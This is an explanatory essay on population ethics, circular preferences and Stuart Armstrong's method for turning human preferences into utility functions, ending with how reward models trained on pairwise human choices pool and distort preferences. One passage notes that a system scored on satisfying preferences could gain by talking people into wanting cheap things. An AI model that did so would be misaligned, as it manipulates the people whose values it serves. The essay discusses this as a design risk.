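Armstrong borrowed two words from calculus for the ways people respond when a chain of small steps contradicts their overall judgement. People who reason differentially trust the steps and accept wherever they lead, while those who reason integrally trust the overall judgement and infer that at least one step must be wrong. Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning about population ethics. He suspects that philosophers overuse differential reasoning because it is easier to take a problem apart and appeal to simple principles. When a concept is unclear, doing so can discard most of what people cared about. He parodies this with a philosopher who makes "human life" rigorous by defining it as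 energy exchange across the membrane of a neurone.

*Integral vs differential ethics, continued* acknowledges a drawback of integral reasoning, which is that the stopping point is fairly arbitrary. The person rejects a step only because of where it leads, and nothing about the step itself distinguishes it from the steps around it. Choosing which grain turns a pile of sand into a heap is arbitrary in the same way. The article still suggests that the approach might suit AI systems. Developers could let a system's values develop under local rules such as consistency, and let overall judgements override the result if it went too far.

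A reader objected that a mismatch shows only that there is an error somewhere, and suggested putting numbers on the steps, such as how much better the universe is with one more barely happy person in it. Armstrong answered that the numbers are value judgements, so whoever chooses them is choosing which values to keep. The reader partly agreed, but thought people should do the calculation before deciding whether they have two sets of values or have just made a mistake.

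Another reader recommended reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements, any of which may be revised, until they fit together. A short version of the mere addition argument has three premises, one rule of inference (transitivity) and one unwelcome conclusion. The person has to give up one of the premises, transitivity, or their opposition to the conclusion. If they were equally likely to give up any of the five, they would keep their opposition four times out of five.

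By that count, a chain of a thousand steps would almost never persuade anyone. This has some merit if errors in the steps are independent. If each step had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 63%. But the steps in these chains are nearly identical, and people accept them all for the same reason. The thousand acceptances are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand, and if that reason is sound, the length of the chain is no objection.

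### Accepting the conclusion

Some people accept the chain's conclusion. One reader of Armstrong's first essay found the repugnant conclusion obviously true, and opposed contraception partly because it keeps the population down. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Their view is easier to hold if direct judgements about worlds with such large populations are unreliable, which they may well be, since nobody can picture a trillion lives.

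But the comparison of A+ with Z also involves a trillion lives. Anyone who distrusts the direct comparison of A with Z because it involves so many lives should distrust this one too, unless they base it on a principle rather than on imagining the two worlds. The principles also lead to a "very repugnant conclusion" that Armstrong describes, in which creating trillions of people in unremitting agony improves the world as long as enough happy people are created with them. Someone who accepts Z because of the steps needs a reason to reject this conclusion.

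### Rejecting a step

People who judge populations by their average level can object to the first step. The extra people in A+ lower the average from 100 to 1.99, which makes A+ much worse than A by that standard. But suppose someone must add either those 990 billion people or ten billion people at level −1, whose lives are worse than no life at all. Adding the ten billion leaves an average of 49.5, so a person who goes by averages has to prefer that option. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. Nebel argues that a modified average view is worth taking seriously, though he finds it problematic too.

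Others say that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody who would exist anyway, so the additional lives are no improvement. Armstrong objects that this view would also make it acceptable to have a baby who was certain to be miserable. He treats such theories as attempts to use differential reasoning to fix a problem that people noticed through integral reasoning.

Several readers preferred to reject the second step because, they argued, sharing happiness more equally can be a loss. That is plausible when ten billion people fall from 100 to 2. In the gentler chain, they must also apply this objection to the first round, where half the people fall from 100 to 76 and the other half rise from 50 to 76.

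Or they may think that the best lives contain a good that no quantity of mediocre living can match. Nebel develops a view of this kind, on which no population of lives barely worth living contains as much wellbeing as a population of excellent ones. It is hard to say where this good disappears as lives get worse. At some point a small drop in quality would have to outweigh any number of additional people, and Nebel uses unranked pairs to soften this implication.

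### Leaving a step unranked

Parfit himself suggested that A+ is not worse than A, and yet not at least as good either. Later writers turned this into a theory called critical-band utilitarianism. They subtract a critical level c from each person's wellbeing before adding up, and they use a whole range of levels instead of one. World X is at least as good as world Y only if

Σ(xᵢ − c) ≥ Σ(yᵢ − c) for every c in the range,

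where xᵢ and yᵢ are the wellbeing levels of the people in each world. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5. Counting people in units of ten billion, the three worlds score as follows:

| Critical level | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 199 | 200 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 5 | 95 | −301 | −300 |

Z is better than A+ at every level, so the second step holds. A+ is better than A at some levels and worse at others, so the first step fails, and the chain doesn't show that Z is better than A.

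The escape is incomplete because Z and A are also unranked. This means Z is not worse than A, though most people think it is. Raising the bottom of the range to 3 puts A above Z at every level in the range, but it also brings back the sadistic conclusion. Adding ten billion people at level −1 then gives a score of at least 89, while adding 990 billion people at level 1 gives at most −101.

John Broome objects, and Nebel agrees, that the theory doesn't explain the gap. Two options are usually hard to rank because they offer different goods. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between fighting in the war and caring for his mother, and there is no exchange rate between honour and love. But A+ has everything A has, plus more good lives, so it is hard to name any respect in which it is worse.

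Spectrum arguments about pain escape this objection, because severity and numbers are different considerations. But they raise another problem, which Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz described in 2018. Suppose that for every level of pain, some number of people suffering slightly less would be worse. Then a philosopher can build the chain from those numbers, and every pair in it will be ranked. Blocking every such chain requires two nearly identical pains such that no number of people with the milder one is definitely worse than one person with the harsher one. Handfield and Rabinowicz found the same difficulty if the comparison is vague instead of unranked. Vagueness does at least explain why nobody can point to the faulty step, as in the paradox of the heap.

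### Denying that "better than" is transitive

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin keep all the judgements and give up transitivity. On Temkin's account, what matters in a comparison can depend on what is being compared. Between two neighbouring tortures, a large difference in the number of victims makes up for a small difference in pain. Between torture and specks of dust, the number of victims no longer matters, because no individual suffers seriously from a speck. The woman with the three boxes of ornaments also judged each pair by a different feature. The article *Rational Intransitive Preferences* defends a similar view of choice as essentially comparative, and argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

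The traditional objection is that someone with circular preferences can be exploited. The self-torturer would return his $10 million to get back to setting 0, where he would again want to take the first $10,000. Each time around, he would endure a thousand weeks of rising pain and end up no richer. He could avoid this by looking ahead, as Quinn advised, but then he would decline steps that he says he prefers.

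In 2018 Nebel gave an argument that doesn't depend on exploitation. It starts with a spectrum from one torture to a vast number of specks, in which each outcome is supposedly worse than the one before. Nebel adds the same very good experience to every outcome, one that makes up for the specks but not for the torture. The first combination is then not good overall, and the last one is. Somewhere along the spectrum, a combination that is not good comes just before one that is, and by the logic of the spectrum the good one is worse. Nebel thinks a good combination can't be worse than one that is not good, so at least one of the spectrum's comparisons must be false.

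An opponent could reply that "good" just means better than nothing happening, so the claim that good things are always better than things that are not good already assumes a kind of transitivity. But anyone who rejects even this kind of transitivity can no longer infer, from the fact that one outcome is good and another bad, that the first is better. Few people who found the original argument appealing would want to give up that inference.

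Armstrong's learner has to produce a utility function, so if a person's considered preferences really go in a circle, it must override at least one of them.

### Whether people's choices go in circles

Psychologists and economists have looked for such circles since the 1950s. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that people who judge by several criteria will sometimes have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

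| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In each pair, they chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. No student had the reverse cycle of preferences, so careless answers are an unlikely explanation. But each student saw each pair only once, so we can't tell whether their preferences were stable.

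Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, repeated his questions many times. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to take the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart. He tested 18 Harvard students, picked the eight who seemed to do this, and had them choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. The first of the eight chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had circles in their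 majority choices, and Tversky counted five of these results as statistically significant.

In a second experiment, with 15 students selected from 36, Tversky found similar circular preferences in choices between college applicants. None of the students had noticed them. One looked at the record and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the rule the students seemed to have followed, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose.

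Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute the usual reading of these results. They imagine a student who repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three, so her majority choices form a circle. But she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place closer to it, so her preferences are transitive on every occasion.

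They therefore test something else. Let P(x, y) be the share of occasions on which a person chooses x over y. If the person has some transitive ranking on every occasion, even a different one each time, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, would fail with a sum of 1.1, even though their majority choices form no cycle. Tversky's first participant also fails, with a sum of 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15 for a, d and e. With 20 choices per pair, however, chance could easily produce an excess this large.

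Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight participants after allowing for chance. They tested 107 sets of group data from earlier research and found four violations, about what chance would produce. In their own replication, 18 people who had not been preselected each made 818 choices. One person violated the condition significantly, with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and paperbacks. Simulations suggested that the test would detect a real violation about three times in four.

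Later work has reopened the question. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. Their models made predictions for only some of the participants. For two-thirds of those, the best-fitting model was one that predicts circles. Ranyard and colleagues also cite a 2014 analysis that found strong evidence against the condition above for three of Tversky's eight participants. The best-fitting model may not be the only one that fits, so these results don't settle the question.

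Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to address this problem. People choose more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they make the most mistakes. So if someone usually chooses x over y, and the rarer choices of y are slow, those choices are probably errors. More exactly, the method counts x as preferred if, for every time limit t, the person chooses x within t at least as often as y. This inference holds for any pattern of errors that averages out to zero.

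They applied the method to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, and looked only at loops of gambles in which the method could establish every preference. On average, 19% of a person's loops were circular in the first experiment and 14% in the second. One participant preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. In the most common circles, as in this one, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but made the opposite choice when those trade-offs were combined into one large one.

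Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to lead people into circular choices, and for some sets a circle was the most common pattern. They started from a paradox about which lottery is more likely to pay more. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third five times in nine, and the third beats the first five times in nine. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle.

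Some people's choices therefore seem to go in circles, though most cases that look circular may only reflect changing tastes and mistakes. Like these people, the self-torturer accepts small trade-offs that he would reverse in one large one, so the experiments make Quinn's story more believable as psychology. They help less with the ethics, because they involve small prizes and few options, and because a person can have circular preferences while wishing they did not, as Tversky's student briefly seemed to.

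### A hundred people and their smiles

Armstrong built a small model to show how a learner might combine a preference about steps with a preference about the result. He chose smiles because his readers already had firm opinions about population ethics. There are 100 people, and n of them are smiling. Someone thinks that any world is better if more people smile, but finds it creepy if almost everyone does. Armstrong gives each preference a utility function:

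U₁(n) = 2n − 100

U₂(n) = 2 × min(94 − n, 0)

U₁ rises by 2 with every smile. U₂ is 0 up to 94 smiles, then falls by 2 with each further smile and reaches −12 at 100.

To put the two on a common scale, he divides each by the difference between its highest value and its average over all 101 worlds. For U₁ this is 100 − 0 = 100. For U₂ it is 0 − (−42/101), or about 0.42. The rescaled functions are

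Û₁(n) = n/50 − 1

Û₂(n) = (101/21) × min(94 − n, 0),

and the learner maximises w₁Û₁ + w₂Û₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Up to 94, each smile adds w₁/50 and costs nothing. After that, each smile still adds w₁/50 but costs 101w₂/21. With equal weights, the total climbs slowly to 0.88 at 94 smiles, drops to about −3.9 at 95 and ends near −28.

The optimum stays at 94 unless the person hardly minds universal smiling. With w₁ = 1, gain and loss balance when 101w₂/21 = 1/50, which gives w₂ = 21/5050, or about 0.004. The best world has 94 smiles if w₂ is above that value and 100 if it is below. At exactly that value, every world from 94 smiles up is equally good.

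So the learner accepts the first 94 steps and rejects the last six. Given the two functions, it doesn't need a precise weight, because any value of w₂ above 0.004 gives the same answer. Armstrong avoids the kind of arbitrary stopping point that troubled him about integral reasoning by writing the point into U₂, which starts to fall at 95. But someone who only feels that universal smiling is creepy, or that Z is worse than A, has not supplied this number.

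The threshold weight also depends on how the functions are scaled, and Armstrong calls his scaling method somewhat arbitrary. If he had divided each function by its full range, 200 for U₁ and 12 for U₂, the threshold would have been 0.06, about 14 times as high. His method gives great influence to a preference that rules out only a few worlds. He defends this by arguing that the other preferences can still determine the choice among the remaining worlds.

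The method also doesn't always produce a compromise. Armstrong reverses both preferences, so that smiles are bad but near-universal smiling is good. With equal weights, the best world has no smiles. When w₂ rises past 585/303, about 1.9, the best world changes to one with 100 smiles, and no weight makes an intermediate number best.

Armstrong suggests that in population ethics, U₁ could be total wellbeing, and U₂ could be average wellbeing or a dislike of worlds where everyone is badly off. He also says the proper way to settle such conflicts is to ask why the person likes smiles and why they find universal smiling creepy, a step the model leaves out. If they fear that something is forcing people to smile, for example, they may have no objection to 100 sincere smiles.

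The model also omits how the person came to hold the first preference. U₁ ranks each additional smile as an improvement, and so ranks 100 smiles above none. Someone who has only compared worlds one smile apart has not made that larger comparison. The learner infers that ranking by transitivity, then weighs it against the person's direct judgement that a world of universal smiling is creepy.

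## Whether the immediate or the reasoned answer should count

Someone who finds universal smiling creepy might think about it for an hour and decide that nothing is wrong with it. A learner would then have two answers from the same person. Armstrong's method relies on the immediate answer, but the person might well want an AI system to act on the reasoned one.

### In favour of the first answer

A person's first answer is the closest a questioner can get to the preferences that person already held. *One-step hypothetical preferences* aims for "an unvarnished initial reaction" and keeps questions short so that the questioner has little room to shape the reply. Armstrong expects that longer conversations can create more extreme preferences. A system that also earns its score by satisfying those preferences would do best to create ones that are easy to satisfy, for example by talking people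 into wanting violins if violins were cheap.

Reasoning also has no obvious stopping point. Ruth might reach one conclusion about the sea after an hour and another after a week, and both could depend on what she thought of first. Armstrong worries that people who reflect for a very long time may drift from what they cared about, or settle on a view more or less by chance.

Armstrong wants to allow some reflection, and hopes to present people with moral problems they have never met. He calls this the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. However, Armstrong asks only what people think when they first meet the problem.

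### In favour of the considered answer

In the violin example, Armstrong says the person's attitude changes after one or two questions, which taints any further answers. A reader asked whether the first answers might be the tainted ones, since we usually expect people's opinions to become more valid as they think longer.

Suppose someone first prices the violin at 8 because it is charming, then lowers the price to 3 after remembering that nobody at home plays and that their last small ornament is still in a drawer. Most people would trust the 3. But if the questioner had asked, "Wouldn't your daughter love it?", the person might have raised the price to 9. Both revisions follow further thought, so the amount of thought can't explain why one is better. The difference is that the person reached 3 by remembering true things they had overlooked, whereas they would have reached 9 because the questioner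 chose what they thought about.

A learner could reduce this problem by leaving the person alone to think and adding no information. The person could still talk themselves into something, but the learner would not be steering them. Armstrong recognises a similar trade-off in deciding how long a period to draw answers from. A short period gives momentary urges too much influence, and a long one leaves more room for manipulation and drift.

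### Separating beliefs from values

A person's verdict mixes what they value with what they believe, however long they think about it. This is the best reason to break composite answers into their parts, as the relic example shows.

Armstrong would not send ten firefighters in at a 10% risk that all of them die, which is one expected death. Suppose he would send them in at 5%, or half an expected death. The middle column below gives invented values he might place on the relic, measured in lives, that fit both decisions. Then suppose a curator reveals that the cathedral had been displaying a modern replica.

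| What saving the relic achieves | Value if it is medieval | Value if it is a replica |
|---|---|---|
| A medieval artefact survives | 0.3 | 0 |
| Future visitors appreciate it | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Believers, French people and lovers of history are satisfied | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The total falls below 0.5, so a learner that has recorded the parts can predict that he would now keep the crew out, while one that has recorded only "send them in at 5%" cannot. A fire chief might also say "send them in at 5%", but because her rule is to accept any risk up to 5% when something is burning. She would still send the crew in for the replica.

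Armstrong wants his procedure to correct a person's false beliefs in this way, but not their values. A selfish person gets a selfish utility function, as long as their selfishness doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

The simple judgements that remain after taking an answer apart can still depend on beliefs. The person who says that millions have worshipped the relic, and that one life is little to give up for it, makes a single comparison, but would presumably reconsider on learning that only a few dozen people had ever worshipped it. Ruth's simple preference for the sea likewise depends on what weather she pictures. The learner would have to find out which beliefs each simple judgement depends on, and people may not know.

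### Why the parts do not add up to the verdict

A learner that had only the simple preferences that make up a composite one would also miss the value judgement a person makes in choosing what to consider. *Simple and composite partial preferences* therefore counts the reasoning as a meta-preference.

Suppose the learner asks Armstrong separately about the firefighters' families, whom he did not mention, and he says the grief caused by each death is as bad as losing another 0.8 of a life. At a 5% risk, the expected loss rises from 0.5 lives to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. This exceeds the medieval relic's value of 0.8, so the learner predicts he would keep the crew out, but he would actually send them in.

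He may have forgotten the families, in which case the learner has corrected an oversight. Or he may have left them out on purpose, because he thinks a fire brigade should not treat the life of a firefighter with no family as worth less. The learner would then be overriding one of his values. The list of parts is the same in both cases.

Armstrong openly makes one such choice when he warns himself about status quo bias. A learner that recorded his wish to save the relic but not this warning could give the wish more weight than he does.

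The verdict can help here, even if the learner doesn't count it as a preference. Let k be the total weight Armstrong gives to one death, including whatever he thinks relevant. If he would send the crew in at 5% but not at 10%, the relic's value lies between 0.5k and k. A value of 0.8 fits if k is 1, which leaves out the families, but is too low if k is 1.8, which includes them. So either a number is wrong or Armstrong does not count the families, and the learner can ask him which.

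### Estimating facts in parts

Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they break a question into parts, mostly with factual questions, because these have right answers. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an early experiment by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not Stuart Armstrong) and two colleagues. They gave 151 students up to five questions, such as how many people dropped out of American high schools in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the share of people in education, the share of those who were in high school, and the share of those who dropped out. The researchers then multiplied these estimates.

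The table shows how far off the median answer was in the two groups that received all five questions. A factor of 2 means the estimate was double or half the true number.

| Question | Group 2, direct | Group 2, in parts | Group 3, direct | Group 3, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the United States | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
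| Pounds of tobacco produced | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards entered in a radio contest | 831.3 | 147.8 | 351.0 | 184.7 |

Estimating in parts was significantly more accurate than answering directly in 9 of 13 comparisons and worse in one, counting a group that answered only three of the questions. It helped most with the questions students knew least about. The size of the benefit varied a lot, though. The median direct answer about tobacco was off by a factor of 103 in one group and 9 in another, and only about 25 students answered each version.

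Researchers had chosen the parts for these students. Armstrong and colleagues also compared 11 people who broke two problems down themselves with 11 who received a ready-made breakdown. The first group did worse on both problems, though not significantly. The comparison is relevant to the relic because there the person has to break the problem down themselves.

Later results are mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that working in parts helped with nine problems about extreme and uncertain quantities, but not with six others. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions more accurately and more consistently when they judged probabilities in parts. *Divide and conquer?* asked people for ranges of possible values instead of single estimates. Working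 in parts did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the experimenter or the participants chose the parts.

The evidence therefore supports breaking down the factual estimates in a composite answer when the quantities are large and unfamiliar, such as how many people would visit the relic over the next few centuries. It doesn't show that people weigh values better in parts, because there is no recorded figure for how much a relic is worth to someone that their answer could be checked against.

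### Whether judging in parts is more consistent

Without right answers, researchers usually check whether people give the same answer twice. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, worked out how random errors combine when someone rates an option on several attributes and adds the ratings up. The usual formula for an option's overall value is

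V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where each v is the rating on one attribute, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. In the simplest case, the weights are exact and each rating has an independent error with variance σ². The variance of V is then σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), or σ²/n if the weights are equal. With five attributes, it is a fifth of the variance of a single rating.

Errors accumulate in Ruth's chain because she adds whole gaps. A weighing takes an average, so its errors partly cancel. The two kinds of composite answer can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

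The advantage shrinks if the errors are correlated, for instance because the person is in a good mood and rates everything too high. With equal weights and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ρ is 0.5, five attributes reduce it only to 0.6σ². Errors in the weights can reduce the advantage further.

Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, tested the idea by asking people to evaluate options twice, as wholes and in parts. One group saw options with three attributes and the other saw five. Both groups had significantly less random error when they judged in parts, but the group with five attributes did not do significantly better than the group with three.

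A smaller error doesn't necessarily make a ranking more reliable. In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, Cho (1992) had people evaluate six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from one overall rating to ratings on twelve attributes. With more attributes, the scores changed less between sessions, but the correlation between the two sets of scores did not improve significantly.

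Averaging could produce this result. Suppose the real differences between jobs on each attribute have variance s² and are unrelated across attributes. The average of n attributes then has real differences with variance s²/n and errors with variance σ²/n. Both shrink by the same factor, so the share of the variation that is real stays at s²/(s² + σ²). The scores move less from one session to the next, but the jobs' scores are also closer together, so small errors can still reverse their order.

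The method and the measure also matter. In *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*, Morera and Budescu (1998) compared whole judgements with two techniques for judging in parts. In SMARTS, people rate options on each attribute and weight each attribute by how much its range matters. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, they compare attributes and options two at a time, saying how many times better or more important one is than the other.

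If working in parts helps people cope with complexity, its advantage should grow as decisions get more complex. But complexity did not significantly affect how well whole judgements agreed with those built from parts. For each technique, one measure of stability over time also contradicted the principle. Morera and Budescu (2001), in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, found that judgements in parts were more consistent than whole ones when people used the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Working in parts therefore reduced random error in most of these experiments, but the evidence about rankings and stability is less favourable.

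An answer could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. If Armstrong always forgot the families, he would give the same verdict on the relic every time.

### When giving reasons changes the answer

Asking for reasons can also change what people say they like. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with those of experts. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others gave reasons for choosing their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

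In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, and that rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. The averaging calculation above shows how the second effect could arise.

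The design of the jam experiment allows another explanation. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions of any, so they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but only five people took part. The students who gave reasons were also consistent, since they gave high ratings to the jams they praised in writing.

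Expert opinion is an odd standard for Armstrong's purposes, because a student who likes a jam that experts despise is not mistaken about what they like. In the experiment, giving reasons changed the students' answers, but a learner would need to know which answers better reflected their tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that attitudes people reach by thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. They expect this kind of thinking to change attitudes mainly when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a contrary reason happens to come to mind.

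Other experiments compared immediate choices with ones made after thinking. People read about several imaginary cars, one feature at a time, and then chose one immediately, after thinking, or after doing a distracting puzzle. In an early experiment, 60% of the distracted people picked the car with the most good features, compared with 25% of those who had thought about their choice. Many later researchers could not reproduce this result. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option whichever way they chose.

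"Best" in these experiments often meant best by the researchers' weights, which might count cupholders as much as fuel economy. When researchers asked people how important each feature was to them, most people's choices matched the sum of their own ratings, whether they had chosen immediately or after thinking. For a choice like this, a person's first answer, considered answer and feature ratings may all favor the same car. Such agreement is less likely with the relic, where people can disagree about which considerations should count at all.

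### Letting the person decide

Armstrong's method could leave the choice to each person through their meta-preferences, which raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Ruth might want her first reactions to decide where she goes on holiday, and her considered views to decide which charities she supports. Philosophers often want their values to be consistent and well argued, and Armstrong expects their utility functions to reflect this. Someone who distrusts clever arguments would get a utility function closer to their first reactions.

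Some meta-preferences would undermine the limit on persuasion. If a person wants to believe any long theory that sounds convincing, a system could satisfy this wish by talking to them for hours. Armstrong would therefore accept conditional meta-preferences only if a small amount of information can meet their conditions. He also suggests that the wish to believe any convincing theory might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing.

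The learner still has to find out what Ruth's meta-preferences are, and she can answer that question immediately or after thought. Suppose it asks what share of the weight her considered answers should get. Her first answer is a, and her considered answer is b. To combine these two answers, the learner needs to know how much weight considered answers should get, which is what it was asking. If it uses the same share m for this question as for all the others, then

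m = (1 − m)a + mb, so m = a/(1 + a − b).

| First answer (a) | Considered answer (b) | Share that considered answers get (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 57% |
| 1% | 95% | 17% |
| 5% | 99% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% | Any share |

In the top row, Ruth's two answers lead to a reasonable compromise. In the bottom row, her first reaction is to trust only first reactions, and her considered view is to trust only considered views. Every value of m then satisfies the equation, so her answers don't determine m. The two middle rows are close to this case, so shifting each answer by only 4 percentage points moves the result from 17% to 83%.

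Armstrong avoids the circle by putting meta-preferences in order, so that each one applies only to preferences below it. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes how the procedure combines the highest level first, then uses the result to update how it combines the next level down. But no higher level determines how to combine the preferences at the top, so the procedure starts with a default that its designers chose. If that default counts only first reactions, the Ruth in the bottom row will have her first reactions counted at every level, although on reflection she would reject every one of those steps.

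## How reward models trained on human choices treat the difference

Companies that train chatbots on human choices usually record which of two responses a person picked, but not how the person decided. A reward model learns from many people's choices to give each response a score, and the company then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Most reward models link choices to scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

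### The Bradley–Terry model

The chance that someone chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(A over B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function. If A and B have equal utilities, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is 1 point ahead and to 88% if A is 2 points ahead.

The odds of choosing A are the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. In this model, the logarithm of the odds equals U(A) − U(B), so log-odds add up along a chain:

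log-odds of A over D = (U(A) − U(B)) + (U(B) − U(D)).

Suppose people choose the sea over the mountains 73% of the time, and the mountains over home 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 for each choice, and multiplying them gives 7.4 to 1, or 88%, for the sea over home. The formula gives the same 88% whether people compare the sea with home directly or infer their answer from how each compares with the mountains.

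A developer trains the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If people who compare the sea with home directly choose the sea only 60% of the time, no scores fit all three figures. With equal numbers of choices for each pair, the best fit predicts 61% for each link and 72% for the sea over home. Like least squares, this method spreads the disagreement over all three comparisons.

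Inferred answers don't cause this misfit. Suppose everyone has the same utilities and makes independent errors on the first two questions. They choose the sea over the mountains and the mountains over home 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and reverse both choices 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27). If everyone in these two groups infers the third answer, 88% of them, or 53/(53 + 7), say "the sea". The model predicts the same share for a direct comparison, however strong the two preferences are. The scores can therefore fit perfectly no matter how many answers people inferred, even though training treats each inferred answer as new evidence.

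The difference would show up only if a learner looked at all three answers from each person:

| First two answers | Share of people | Say "the sea" after comparing directly | Say "the sea" after inferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea over mountains, mountains over home | 53% | 88% | 100% |
| Home over mountains, mountains over sea | 7% | 88% | 0% |
| No chain between sea and home | 39% | 88% | Cannot infer |

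The 7% in the second row are the most revealing, but a reward model trained on pooled, anonymous choices can't identify them. Even if each choice were linked to a person, some of the 7% may really like home best and would still say "home" after a direct comparison. To rule this out, the learner would have to ask the same people repeatedly.

### What pooling choices does to the scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the person is, which instructions they followed and any errors of judgement. How the person reached an answer is also hidden context if it affects what they choose.

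They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outcomes by their Borda count. An outcome's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Armstrong's first method also counted wins, but it went wrong when some outcomes had more comparisons than others. Comparing every pair equally often removes that problem, but a win still counts the same however much the chooser cares.

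Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 points. On average, the information is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. But users reject it in 80% of the comparisons, so a chatbot trained with the reward model learns to leave it out.

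A reward model trained on human choices recovers the ranking by average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every outcome. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover this ranking from pairwise choices alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since it might let a few people with extreme views decide the result.

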